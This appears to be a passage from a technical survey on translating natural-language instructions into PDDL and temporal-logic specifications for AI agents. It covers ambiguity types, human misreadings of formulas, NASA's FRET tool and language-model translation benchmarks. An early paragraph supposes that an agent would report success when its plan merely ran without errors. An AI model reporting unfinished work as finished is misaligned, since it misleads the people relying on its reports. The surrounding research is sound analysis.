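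These results are weak evidence about current agents. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each, chosen because they were not trained for long reasoning. Corrêa and colleagues found that newer models plan far better. With only 40 solvable tasks and one run per configuration, no difference between prompting strategies or between agent designs remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

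The hidden model also makes it possible to catch mistakes that would be easy to miss. When prompted directly, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite wrote executable plans for 45% of the solvable tasks, but its plans reached the goal in only 25% of them. In the other 20%, every action would have worked, so an agent that took the absence of errors as evidence of success would have reported that it was finished.

Only one of the 1,440 runs on solvable tasks ended with an "impossible" verdict, but the models failed to identify the problem in 328 of the 360 runs on impossible tasks. For models like these, a limit on the number of turns would stop far more hopeless runs than an "impossible" verdict would.

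## Ambiguities that appear when a sentence becomes a formula

The instruction to keep a test suite green, discussed in the previous section, is ambiguous. Its two readings, or formal interpretations, differ on whether the tests must pass throughout or only at the end. The clearest way to tell two readings apart is with a separating history, which satisfies one and violates the other. Here, one such history is a run in which a test fails halfway through and passes again before the agent stops.

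### Ambiguity, vagueness, omission and missing vocabulary

A sentence can also fail to determine a formula for other reasons:

| Problem | Example | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Copy r1 or r2", if it is unclear whether copying both is acceptable | A choice between exact readings |
| Vagueness | "Archive the recent reports" | A boundary, such as a date |
| Omission | "Archive the reports", when a copy would overwrite a colleague's file | A further condition |
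| Missing vocabulary | "Archive r1 before r2", as an end-state goal | A richer language or domain model |

Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifySTL*, build a system that asks users about vagueness and then ambiguity in a requirement before translating the clarified version into signal temporal logic. The system checks for three kinds of vagueness: missing times (as in "soon"), missing numbers and incomplete conditions. In their example, if a signal x₁ exceeds 0.2 between seconds 10 and 150, then x₂ must decrease "for the next 30 seconds". This is vague because it doesn't give the size of the decrease, and it is also ambiguous because the 30 seconds could begin when x₁ first exceeds 0.2 or fall anywhere in the longer period. The user answers that x₂ should decrease by 0.5, starting when x₁ first exceeds 0.2.

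The system's final formula is F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5), which matches neither answer. It measures the 30 seconds from the start of the run, and it requires a value below 0.5 instead of a decrease of 0.5. If x₂ is 0.4 for the first 30 seconds and 0.9 from then on, and x₁ first exceeds 0.2 at second 100, the run satisfies the formula even though x₂ does not decrease after the crossing. A translator can therefore introduce an error even after the user has made the sentence precise.

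Missing vocabulary is common in practice. Of the 90 goals that Balyo and colleagues collected, they chose 45 that PDDL cannot express with the given domain models. Here are some of them, with the likely obstacle:

| Goal | Obstacle |
|---|---|
| Eliminate a bot with a shotgun | The model does not record which weapon killed the bot |
| Eliminate two bots within ten seconds | The model has no clock |
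| A rifleman should win half of all shootouts with other riflemen | The goal is about probabilities |
| Killing a tank should take longer with a rifleman than with a rocket launcher | The goal compares two histories |
| Nobody can build research level 8 before level 6 | The goal is about every possible history |

A new predicate would fix the first, but the last needs a different kind of question. A planner can show that something is possible by finding a plan, so "test that it's possible to build an air fighter" counts as translatable. To show that something is impossible, the planner has to search for a forbidden plan and find none, and even then the result holds only for the model of the game.

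Some goals lose part of their content in translation. Balyo and colleagues classify "Collect 40000 resources as fast as possible" as translatable, but the goal formula can include only the 40,000 resources, so the speed has to go into a separate metric.

### What a phrase applies to

Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, use the instruction "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". The last three words can apply to C alone or to both destinations:

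| Reading | Formula |
|---|---|
| Avoid A only when going to C | F[0,10] B ∨ (F[0,10] C ∧ G[0,10] ¬A) |
| Avoid A in either case | F[0,10] (B ∨ C) ∧ G[0,10] ¬A |

An agent that reaches B by passing through A satisfies the first formula and violates the second. The second formula entails the first, so no history satisfies the second but violates the first.

"While" is also ambiguous. Both formulas apply "avoid A" to the full ten seconds, so an agent that reaches C after four seconds and enters A after seven has not avoided A. Someone who wants the agent to avoid A only until it reaches C would want ¬A U[0,10] C for the part about C. Fushimi and colleagues' method keeps several grammatical analyses of the sentence, but it cannot produce this reading because it always translates "avoid" as "always not" over the whole interval.

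Probabilities have a scope too. "If a copy fails, tell me with probability at least 0.9" has these readings:

- P≥0.9(G(fail → F told)), which covers all runs,
- P≥1(G(fail → P≥0.9(F told))), which covers what happens after a failure.

Suppose copies fail in 5% of runs and the agent never reports the failure. The agent satisfies the first formula, because 95% of runs contain no failure to report, but it violates the second. Distinguishing these readings requires a policy that satisfies one and violates the other, since a single history cannot show how often the agent reports failures.

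### Which reports, and all at once or one by one

Sentences with "every", "a" or a plural often leave the order of the quantifiers open:

| Sentence | Readings | Separating history |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague must read every report | ∃c ∀r F read(c, r), or ∀r ∃c F read(c, r) | Ana reads r1 and r2, and Ben reads r3 |
| At some point, every report must be in both places | F ∀r both(r), or ∀r F both(r) | The agent moves the reports one at a time |
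| The copies may take up at most 500 MB | Each copy, or all of them together | The agent makes three copies of 300 MB |

In the first two rows, the history satisfies only the second formula, and in the third it satisfies only the limit on each copy.

"Archive the reports" also leaves open which reports the person means. Suppose r4 arrives in the working folder while the agent is busy, so that orig(r4) becomes true:

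| Reports that must be archived | Formula | Agent copies r1, r2 and r3 but not r4 | No r4 arrives, and agent deletes all originals without copying them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those in the folder at the start | ∀r (orig(r) → F arch(r)) | satisfied | violated |
| Those in the folder at the end | F(Last ∧ ∀r (orig(r) → arch(r))) | violated | satisfied |
| Those in the folder at any time | G ∀r (orig(r) → F arch(r)) | violated | violated |

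A PDDL quantifier ranges over the objects listed in the problem file. If someone writes the file before report r4 arrives, the goal covers only the first three reports, whatever the person meant.

A single word can also be ambiguous. Balyo and colleagues include the goal of having an army of five tanks in a game that has both pulse tanks and hover tanks. They made this goal ambiguous on purpose and count it as untranslatable.

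### Reached once or kept true

"Get every report into both places" can mean F ∀r both(r), which requires a moment when every report is in both places, or F(Last ∧ ∀r both(r)), which requires every report to be in both places at the end. A plan that copies all three reports and then deletes the originals satisfies only the first formula. An ordinary PDDL goal always has the second meaning.

### "Then", "before" and "until"

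Claudio Menghi and colleagues' catalogue of patterns for robot missions has several versions of "visit A, then B":

| Pattern | Formula | A, B | A, elsewhere, A, B | B, A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequenced visit | F(A ∧ F B) | yes | yes | yes |
| Ordered visit | the same, ∧ (¬B U A) | yes | yes | no |
| Strict ordered visit | the same, ∧ (¬A U (A ∧ X(¬A U B))) | yes | no | no |

The weakest version doesn't enforce any order between facts that stay true once achieved. If we write "archive r1, then r2" as F(arch(r1) ∧ F arch(r2)), an agent that archives r2 first still satisfies it, because both facts hold once it has archived r1. To enforce the order, the formula has to be (¬arch(r2) U arch(r1)) ∧ F arch(r2).

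An end-state goal can sometimes capture "then" without a temporal operator. Balyo and colleagues count "Fire the gun at least once, then reload it" as a translatable goal. If firing uses ammunition, a gun that has been fired and is full at the end must have been reloaded after the last shot.

"Before" and "until" raise the question of whether the second event must happen at all. "Check r1 before deleting it" can mean

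- no deletion without an earlier check: (¬del U chk) ∨ G ¬del,
- the check must happen, and any deletion must come later: ¬del U chk,
- both must happen, in that order: (¬del U chk) ∧ F del.

An agent that does nothing satisfies only the first. An agent that checks the report and stops satisfies the first two.

With "until", people also disagree about whether the first condition has to end. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, contrast a robot that won't leave its dock until its battery is full with one whose motor is on until it reaches its destination. The first robot may stay in the dock after charging, but most people would expect the second to switch off its motor. For "keep the original of r1 until there is a copy", the readings are:

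| Reading | Formula | No copy, original kept | Copy made, original kept | Copy made, original deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The copy is optional | (orig U arch) ∨ G orig | yes | yes | yes |
| The copy must appear | orig U arch | no | yes | yes |
| The original must then go | orig U (arch ∧ ¬orig) | no | no | yes |

The "until" of temporal logic has the middle meaning.

### "If", "unless", "or" and "only"

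Mavridou's *Let's speak FRETish* uses requirements for an autopilot as examples. One is that the autopilot must change to standby "when the pilot is in control". Mavridou asks whether this rule applies every time the condition holds or only when it becomes true, and whether the autopilot must react instantly or within a time limit.

Even if the reaction must be instant, "if the archive is full, send me a message" has three readings. Suppose the archive is full at steps 3, 4 and 5:

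| When the agent checks | Formula | No message | Message at step 3 | Messages at steps 3, 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the start | full → msg | yes | yes | yes |
| Whenever the archive becomes full | (full → msg) ∧ G((¬full ∧ X full) → X msg) | no | yes | yes |
| At every step | G(full → msg) | no | no | yes |

"Delete r1 unless someone is editing it" has a similar problem. If the agent checks for editing only at the start, the formula is ¬edit → F del. If the exception applies throughout, the formula must include G(edit → ¬del). An agent that finds nobody editing r1 but later deletes it while a colleague is editing it satisfies the first formula and violates the second. The first formula also requires nothing if someone is already editing at the start, so it permits deletion in that case, although many people would read "unless" as forbidding it.

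"Copy r1 or r2" can mean copy at least one of them or copy exactly one. An agent that copies both, ending in BBO, satisfies only the first, inclusive reading. A shortest plan copies only one, which satisfies both readings, so it would not reveal that the translation used the wrong reading.

The meaning of "only" depends on which word it limits. "Only copy r1" can mean that the agent must leave the other reports alone, or that it must copy r1 without also deleting the original. Copying r1 and r2 violates the first reading, and moving r1 violates the second. "Only delete reports that have copies" is ambiguous in another way. It restricts which reports the agent may delete, but the person may also expect the agent to delete every report that has a copy.

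### How people misread and miswrite temporal formulas

Unlike the sentences in these examples, a formula has only one meaning, but people often get it wrong. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the study reported in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a roboticist made such a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk and the audience did not notice. They first had 90 students write and answer questions about LTL, then gave the most revealing questions to two more groups of students and to 29 researchers who knew the logic. The questions were about simple systems, such as a panel with three coloured lights.

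A second study, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, collected over 3,000 more answers and included LTLf. The table shows how often people got a translation wrong:

| Group | People | Formula into English | English into formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, logic students in 2021 | 57 | 23% | 47% |
| First study, logic students in 2022 | 11 | 24% | 47% |
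| First study, researchers | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| Second study, students of LTLf in 2023 | 22 | 16% | 21% |
| Second study, students of LTLf in 2024 | 18 | 16% | 25% |
| Second study, symposium on LTLf | 24 | 20% | 34% |
| Second study, beginners before a lecture | 31 | 48% | 66% |
| Second study, beginners after a lecture | 24 | 39% | 63% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, so small differences between rows mean little. The symposium attendees also worked under time pressure. Still, every group did worse at writing formulas than at reading them.

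These are some typical wrong formulas. In the fourth row, X_w is the weak version of "next", which is also true when there is no next state.

| What the formula should require | What people wrote | Why it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Once x holds, y holds from then on | G(x → y) | It lets y stop as soon as x does |
| Red is on in exactly one state | F(red ∧ X G ¬red) | It lets red go on and off several times first |
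| Red never stays on for three states in a row | G ¬X X X red | It forbids red completely from the fourth state on |
| Blue is on, then off, and keeps alternating | blue ∧ G(blue → X_w(¬blue ∧ X_w blue)) | It accepts a finite history with a single blue state |
| Green is on for a while, then off for good | G green U G ¬green | It rejects any history in which green is ever on |

In the first study, the most common error in writing formulas was leaving out an "always", as in the first row. The error in the second row comes from reading "eventually" as "the first time". Two formal methods researchers made this error, as did 14 people in the second study. Greenman and colleagues also found it in a published robotics paper.

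Students also misunderstood "until". Nine of the 11 who explained their reasoning aloud thought that x U y could be true even if y never happened. Others thought that x had to stop when y began. Both are ordinary meanings of the English word, so naming the operator "until" may encourage these mistakes. Worse, one specification language used "after" for "next", and students wrote formulas like "red after not red", as they would in English. The program accepted these formulas but gave them a different meaning. The researchers changed the name to "next_state" in later tests.

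The phrase "turn on" is ambiguous. When asked to formalise "Blue will turn on", some people wrote F blue, while others also required blue to be off at the start. The researchers had intended the first reading but accepted the second as reasonable.

When histories are finite, readers can also make mistakes about length. Greenman and colleagues asked people to describe G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)). Seven answers described an alternating light but missed that the light can never come on, because each red state requires another red state two steps later and a finite history must end. For the same reason, an agent required to follow every backup with another, G(backup → X F backup), can comply only by never making a backup.

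These results come from people working on small puzzles without software to test their formulas, so a practised engineer with good tools would probably do better. The results are still a reason not to rely on a user to approve a formula just by reading it. The students of LTLf were much better at judging whether a given history satisfied a formula, and got only 2% to 3% of their answers wrong.

### NASA's FRET

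A controlled language removes some ambiguities in advance by restricting how people can write. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) uses one called FRETISH. According to *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), a requirement has slots for scope, condition, component, probability, timing and response. For example:

in night_mode upon full Archiver shall within 10 seconds satisfy message_sent

Here the scope is night mode, the condition is that the archive becomes full, the component is the archiver, the timing is "within 10 seconds" and the response is that the archiver has sent a message. Each of the 560 combinations of choices for the slots has its own formula (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*). FRET also explains each requirement in words and diagrams and lets users simulate it (Giannakopoulou,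 Pressburger and colleagues, *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*).

FRET settles many of our earlier questions by definition:

| Question | Meaning in FRETISH |
|---|---|
| Does the condition apply throughout? | "Upon" means when it becomes true, and "whenever" means at every point where it is true |
| With "until", must the stop event happen? | No, but the response must continue if it does not |
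| With "before", must the stop event happen? | No, and without it the response is optional too |
| What does "unless in" a mode require during that mode? | Nothing |
| What does "only in" a mode require? | The response must not happen outside the mode |
| What does a probability apply to? | The timing and response, after the condition |

These definitions help only if people know them. In FRETISH, "if" and "when" mean the same as "upon", so a reader who takes "when the archive is full" to mean "whenever" will be wrong. An engineer who tested the tool reported that conditions and modes "require a deeper grasp of the semantics" than a beginner's intuition provides.

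The tool's developers made a similar mistake. In an early version, their formula for a requirement that applies during a mode imposed no constraint if the mode never ended. They had confused "if the mode ends, the requirement holds until then" with "the requirement holds until the mode ends, if it ever does". Automated tests revealed the error.

Defaults can also hide a choice. If the timing slot is empty, FRET assumes "eventually". *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) reviews four projects in which 66 of the 211 formalised requirements have this timing, either written explicitly or by default. One requirement for an aircraft engine says that if sensors fail while the engine is following the pilot's commands, the controller shall satisfy the control objectives. Because the requirement gives no timing, a controller complies even if it satisfies them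 only once, an hour later.

FRETISH has no quantifiers, so it can't express whether "a colleague must read every report" means the same colleague each time. In one project, Farrell and colleagues used placeholder variables and added the quantifiers after translation. In another, they used a naming convention to cover all the sensors. The response in a FRETISH requirement is a logical expression over names the user chooses, so a name like "archived" or "recent" can be as unclear as the original word.

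Using FRET, Mavridou and colleagues could express 334 of 391 probabilistic requirements from publications, public collections and an industrial partner. Most of the rest needed nested temporal operators or time windows that FRET does not support, such as "between 0.5 and 2 time units".

Someone also has to choose the controlled sentence that matches the original. In Mavridou and colleagues' aviation examples, a detector must work with probability "greater than 0.99%", which becomes > 0.9999 in FRETISH. The correction is almost certainly sensible, but FRET cannot make or check it. Another requirement, to detect something "before 10 time units", becomes "within 10 ticks", which also allows detection at tick 10. The team needed about 30 hours of discussion with its partner to confirm that 21 requirements had the intended meaning.

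### Specification patterns

A catalogue of specification patterns offers ready-made formulas instead of a language. Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett published the best-known one in 1999, drawing on industrial and academic examples. Its "response" pattern, G(p → F s), fits the earlier rule that every request gets a reply. Its "precedence" pattern, (¬p U s) ∨ G ¬p, fits the rule that refunds come only after a policy check. Whoever uses a pattern also chooses its scope, such as the whole history or the part after some event. Menghi and colleagues based their patterns for robots on hundreds of missions written in ordinary language.

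Patterns help most with errors in writing formulas. Someone who picks "strict ordered visit" does not have to nest two "until" operators correctly. But they still have to notice that "then" could mean any of three patterns, and a catalogue of patterns does not determine which reports "the reports" are or whether "or" allows both.

A language model can now make these choices. In ARTEMIS, a system by Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), a model translates free text into structured language before the system produces temporal logic. If the text says "when the archive is full", the model must choose between "upon" and "whenever", and either choice gives a valid formula.

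## How accurately language models translate goals

A language model can write a valid formula that means the wrong thing, so its measured accuracy depends heavily on how strict the test is. Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, present a benchmark for translation into PDDL with three tests:

- The output is parseable if a program can read it as PDDL.
- It is solvable if it is parseable and some plan leads from its starting state to its goal.
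- It is correct if it describes the same planning problem as the reference answer.

Suppose someone asks an agent to move the three reports, and the model writes

```
(:goal (and (arch r1) (arch r2) (arch r3)
            (not (orig r1)) (not (orig r2))))
```

The goal is missing the condition on the original of r3. It parses, and a planner can achieve it in five steps by copying all three reports and deleting two originals. The agent then stops in AAB, with r3 still in the working folder. The goal passes the first two tests but fails the third, because it accepts AAB as well as AAA, and the correct goal accepts only AAA.

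### Testing whether two goals mean the same

Comparing the text of two goals is too strict, since the same conditions can appear in a different order. Zuo and colleagues instead use an algorithm with three steps:

1. Turn the starting state and the goal into graphs, with a node for each object and each fact, and edges from each fact to its objects.
2. Add to the goal every fact that holds in all the goal states the agent can reach.
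3. Look for a one-to-one matching between the objects in the two problems that makes the graphs identical.

The second step matters if, for example, r1 has already moved and the agent starts in AOO. A goal that mentions only r2 and r3 then means the same as one that also mentions r1, because r1 can never leave A. This step needs hand-written rules for each domain. Zuo and colleagues wrote them for stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles.

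Two LTLf formulas φ and ψ are equivalent if no history satisfies exactly one of them. A history that does is called a separating history, and it satisfies (φ ∧ ¬ψ) ∨ (¬φ ∧ ψ).

The Embodied Agent Interface, a benchmark for household tasks, gives partial credit. As Embodied Agent Eval's *Goal Interpretation* explains, a program compares the model's goal conditions with a reference. It computes precision, the share of the model's conditions that are in the reference, and recall, the share of the reference's conditions that the model included. Our faulty goal leaves the job unfinished, but its precision of 5/5 and recall of 5/6 combine into a high F1 score of 0.91.

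The same benchmark also counts format errors and references to objects or states that do not exist. This helps to separate three kinds of error:

| Error | Example | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | A missing bracket | A parser |
| Grounding, with a name that does not exist | (archived r1), when the predicate is arch | A check against the domain model |
| Grounding, with the wrong existing name | (orig r1) in place of (arch r1) | A reference answer or a person |
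| Meaning | No condition on the original of r3 | A reference answer or a person |

### Translating only the goal

In September 2026, Balyo and colleagues tested six language models on the 90 goals from the previous section, which come from eight domains. They gave each language model the domain model, a list of objects and the goal in English. For the 45 goals that could not be expressed, the correct response was to say so.

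| Model | Correct | Goals written for inexpressible requests | Expressible requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 4 | 2 |
| o3 | 93% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93% | 3 | 3 |

All six models date from 2025. The best and worst are only about three goals apart, which is too little to rank them.

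The percentages imply about 33 errors. In 18, a model wrote a goal for a request that could not be expressed, and in 9 it refused a request that could be. One response had invalid syntax. In the remaining five or so, a model translated an expressible goal but got the meaning wrong.

Writing a goal for an inexpressible request is the more dangerous mistake. For example, a model asked to translate a request to eliminate a bot with a shotgun might write a goal that requires only the bot's elimination. The planner would then find a plan, and nothing would indicate that the goal omitted the shotgun. An earlier version of the prompt produced many such errors, which Balyo and colleagues reduced by listing reasons why a goal might be inexpressible.

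The scores may somewhat overstate accuracy. A PDDL expert reviewed every goal that did not exactly match a reference, but any refusal of an inexpressible request counted as correct, whatever reason the model gave. Some of those requests were also easy to recognise as inexpressible, such as one to test keyboard shortcuts in a planning model that has no keyboard. About a third of the expressible goals came from standard planning domains and stated every condition explicitly, as in "Shot 1 must contain cocktail 4". However, people with no experience of PDDL wrote more than half of the goals, so they are more realistic than most benchmark text.

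### Where the figure of 24.8% to 34.2% comes from

Dantas and colleagues report much lower accuracy in their 2026 survey, with 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL semantically correct on one benchmark. They call specification the bottleneck for safe agents.

On the Planetarium benchmark, GPT-4o scored 24.8% without examples or extra training, although 96.1% of its outputs were parseable and 94.4% were solvable. Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model, scored 34.2% after fine-tuning on the benchmark's training data. Both models were released in 2024.

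| | Balyo and colleagues | Planetarium |
|---|---|---|
| What the model writes | The goal | The objects, the starting state and the goal |
| Models | Six from 2025 | GPT-4o, o1-mini and three sizes of Gemma 2, all from 2024 |
| Source of the text | Employees of a company | Templates |
| Inexpressible requests | Half | None |
| Test | Match with a reference, or an expert's judgment | Equivalence of the whole problem |

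A model is more likely to make a mistake when it writes the whole problem than when it writes only the goal, because it has to write more facts. Most of Planetarium's block-stacking problems list more than 40 facts. A model that gets each fact right with probability 0.98, independently of the others, would get a five-fact goal completely right 90% of the time but a 50-fact problem only 36% of the time.

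Many of the errors also had little to do with understanding the goal. The block-stacking and ball-carrying domains do not have object types, but the models kept adding them, probably because other versions of these domains use them. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this error. A planner that rejects undeclared types would still fail on these problems, but a program could detect the mistake and often fix it.

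Accuracy depends most on the age of the model. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* reports results for newer models on about 60 Planetarium problems, using the same equivalence test. Each model had up to three attempts, with feedback between them.

| Model | Correct on first attempt | Correct after repair | Correct after repair, with an example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
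| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.3% | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 93.2% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.7% | 100% | 100% |

These models also had to write the whole problem, so the difficulty of that task cannot explain why GPT-5.5 did so much better than GPT-4o. The range of 24.8% to 34.2% is therefore a poor guide to what stronger models can do.

The new scores probably overstate the improvement somewhat. The problems in this part of the study list about 18 facts on average, so they are smaller than most of Planetarium's. The benchmark has also been public since 2024, and newer models may have been trained on parts of it. The scores don't include any model released in the second half of 2026, so they don't show how well the latest models translate goals.

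### Repair and planner feedback

The repair procedure in that study does not use the reference answer, since a real user would not have one. It accepts an output if

- it parses,
- it uses only names and types that the domain model allows,
- a planner finds a plan and a validator confirms it,
- a language model acting as a critic judges that it matches the description.

Otherwise the model receives the list of problems and tries again.

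With GPT-4.1-mini, this procedure accepted 50.0% of the Planetarium outputs, but only 26.7% were correct. In three other domains, where the researchers could compare only the structure of the files, repair lowered the share that matched the reference from 66.7% to 56.7%, because the feedback led the model to change files that already matched.

The researchers checked 24 of the critic's verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. In the other 11, the critic had accepted 3 unfaithful translations and rejected 8 faithful ones. They chose these cases to cover different outcomes, so the numbers don't estimate how often the critic is wrong, but they are a reason not to treat a critic's approval as proof that a translation is faithful.

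Problems with numbers and durations look much harder. In six such domains, 98.3% of GPT-5.5's outputs were accepted, but only 6.7% matched the reference's structure. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 93.3% and 25.0%. No equivalence test was available for these domains, so it is unclear how many of the mismatches change the meaning. A structural mismatch can be harmless. On Planetarium, every Claude Opus 4.7 output was equivalent to the reference, although only 76.7% matched its structure. But some differences, such as a missing instruction to minimise cost, change what the planner should do.

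Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, studied planner feedback for smaller models. Their benchmark, NL-PDDL-Bench, has about 460,000 solvable problems in 13 domains, with up to 40 objects each. They fine-tuned four open-weight models and tested them on 1,000 problems, with up to five rounds of feedback from a validator and a planner. These are the results for Llama 3.1-8B:

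| Set-up | Parseable | Solvable, among parseable outputs | Average overlap with the reference's facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.3% | 9.7% | 52.9% |
| Fine-tuned | 85.7% | 80.1% | 82.5% |
| Fine-tuned, with feedback | 84.9% | 80.7% | 82.8% |

Fine-tuning accounts for almost all of the improvement. But for GPT-OSS-20B, it lowered the solvable share from 37.5% to 29.7%, and feedback then raised it to 37.6%.

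Planner feedback works best for mistakes that make a problem unsolvable. In one example, a model omits the fact that two places are connected, so no truck can travel between them. The planner fails, and the model can add the missing fact. Our faulty goal would not make the planner fail, so this feedback would not reveal the mistake. NL-PDDL-Bench does not test equivalence either, so its results do not establish how many of the solvable problems are correct.

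*Benchmarking LLM Pipelines*, which compares several systems for translation into PDDL, found that models improved substantially when the error messages they received as feedback were more informative and structured.

### Translation into temporal logic

Many systems that translate English into temporal logic first replace phrases with placeholders. "Wait until the archive opens" becomes "prop1 until prop2", which is easier to turn into a formula. The system must then link each placeholder to a predicate in the domain model.

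English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, test these steps separately. Their benchmark, VLTL-Bench, has three settings, and its sentences come from 43 templates. The table gives the best result for each step:

| Step | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the phrases (average overlap) | 94.4% | 96.6% | 93.1% |
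| Write the formula, given the correct placeholders | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Link every phrase in a sentence to the correct predicate | 68.6% | 51.4% | 13.0% |
| All steps together | 54.4% | 60.1% | 46.2% |

Grounding is the weakest step. In the warehouse, for example, a system has to recognise that "drop off the long chair to the loading dock" means deliver(bench, loading_dock). The models used for grounding were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, so stronger models might do much better. Some of the paraphrases are also odd enough that a person could get them wrong.

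The scores in the bottom row are hard to reconcile with the row above, because a system that links every phrase correctly in at most 13.0% of warehouse sentences should not get 46.2% of the formulas right. The bottom row probably uses a weaker test. VLTL-Bench supplies one history that satisfies the correct formula and one that violates it, and eight of the nine end-to-end scores in the paper equal the share of formulas that classify both histories correctly.

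A wrong formula can pass that test. Suppose the request is to archive r1 before r2, which translates to ¬arch(r2) U arch(r1). In the good history the agent archives r1 and then r2, and in the bad one it archives only r2. The formula F arch(r1) classifies both correctly, but it also allows the agent to archive r2 before r1.

**Forcing correct grammar.** A program can guarantee a well-formed formula by letting the model choose only symbols that the grammar allows next. English, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs*, apply this restriction during both training and use. At each step, their system GraFT chooses from at most 20 symbols, compared with about 32,000 for the same kind of model without the restriction. They tested it on three datasets of commands:

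| Dataset | Different formulas | Accuracy after training on all three datasets | Accuracy after training on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 39 | 99.9% | 63.2% |
| GLTL | 188 | 99.8% | 41.1% |
| Navigation | 142 | 99.1% | 21.2% |

The near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because each dataset repeats a small number of formulas in many different wordings. A system can do well by recognising which familiar formula a sentence expresses. Unfamiliar sentences explain only part of the drop in the last column, since GraFT also scored just 48% to 73% in those experiments on the datasets it had trained on. It still beat an earlier system, NL2TL, on every dataset left out of training.

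*LTLGuard* (2026) combines grammar constraints with relevant examples. For the small model Mistral-7B, one version raised the share of well-formed formulas from 10.0% to 92.8%, and the share with the correct meaning from 7.1% to 38.5%. The proportion of well-formed formulas that were correct fell from about seven in ten to about four in ten, so passing a syntax check became weaker evidence of a correct translation for this model. In its best version, the larger Mistral-Nemo-12B also produced 92.8% well-formed formulas, and 67.1% of all its formulas had the correct meaning.

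Further automatic checks leave a similar gap. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tests whether a formula is well-formed, satisfiable by some history, and non-trivial. Of its translations, 86.2% passed all three checks, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 7.1% and 15.4% on equivalence. Those models date from 2024, and the PDDL results show that such scores can quickly become outdated.

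### How benchmark sentences differ from requests

Most of these benchmarks generate the English from the formal answer. For example, *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) describes a procedure that generates formulas, turns each into English with fixed rules, and has language models paraphrase the result. This makes it easy to produce thousands of examples with known answers. But the English usually contains everything the formula needs, while a person who asks for "the reports" may never have decided whether to include a report that arrives later.

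*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) makes its tests harder in other ways. One test uses predicates that the system is not given in advance, another uses formula shapes absent from its training data, and a third uses 599 paraphrased commands for a mine rover. These test whether a translator can handle new vocabulary and structures, but each command still has a single reference formula.

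Balyo and colleagues' goals are the main exception, because people wrote them without starting from a formula. But the correct response to the ambiguous goal about five tanks was to refuse it, so the test does not measure whether a model can work out which tanks the person meant or ask a question to find out.

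## Finding the intended reading before the agent acts

Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can judge whether a specification is right. A working agent has no reference answer to check against, so it has to ask the user for the missing information, and every question takes the user's time.

### Keeping several readings

An agent can put off choosing a reading. Fushimi and colleagues keep every reading that the grammar of a sentence allows, in three steps:

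1. A parser analyses the sentence and keeps up to 40 grammatical analyses, each with a score.
2. Fixed templates turn each analysis into a formula. "Reach B" always becomes an "eventually" and "while" always becomes an "and", so the readings differ only in how the words group together.
3. The system drops malformed formulas, merges equivalent ones and adds up their scores. It then scales the totals so that they sum to 1.

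The researchers tested this on 12 sentences. The seven unambiguous ones each produced one formula. The other five produced 14 in total, which were exactly the readings the researchers had identified by hand. ChatGPT, asked to list the readings of the same five sentences, found 11 of the 14. The system needs explicit time limits in the sentence and covers only a few kinds of instruction, so the test shows only that the idea works on suitable sentences.

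The scores measure how strongly the parser favors each reading, and nobody has tested whether they match how often people mean each one. For the sentence about reaching B or C "while avoiding A", the two readings score 0.68 and 0.32. Another sentence tells the agent to reach B and then C, each within a time limit, "while avoiding A". The reading in which the agent avoids A only on the way to C scores 0.99, though many people would expect the agent to avoid A from the start.

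### Asking about the sentence

ClarifySTL, the question-asking system by Fang and colleagues, uses one fine-tuned model to detect vagueness and a separate classifier to detect ambiguity. When a sentence is ambiguous, a language model writes several candidate formulas, translates each back into English and looks for differences to decide what to ask. The system keeps asking until it detects no more problems.

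The table shows how often the resulting formula and the reference agreed on whether a sampled signal satisfies the requirement. KGST was the best earlier system.

| System | DeepSTL benchmark | STL-DivEn benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| KGST, which asks nothing | 70.3% | 73.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, asking nothing | 58.4% | 71.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, asking questions | 63.2% | 69.5% |
| ClarifySTL | 82.7% | 84.9% |

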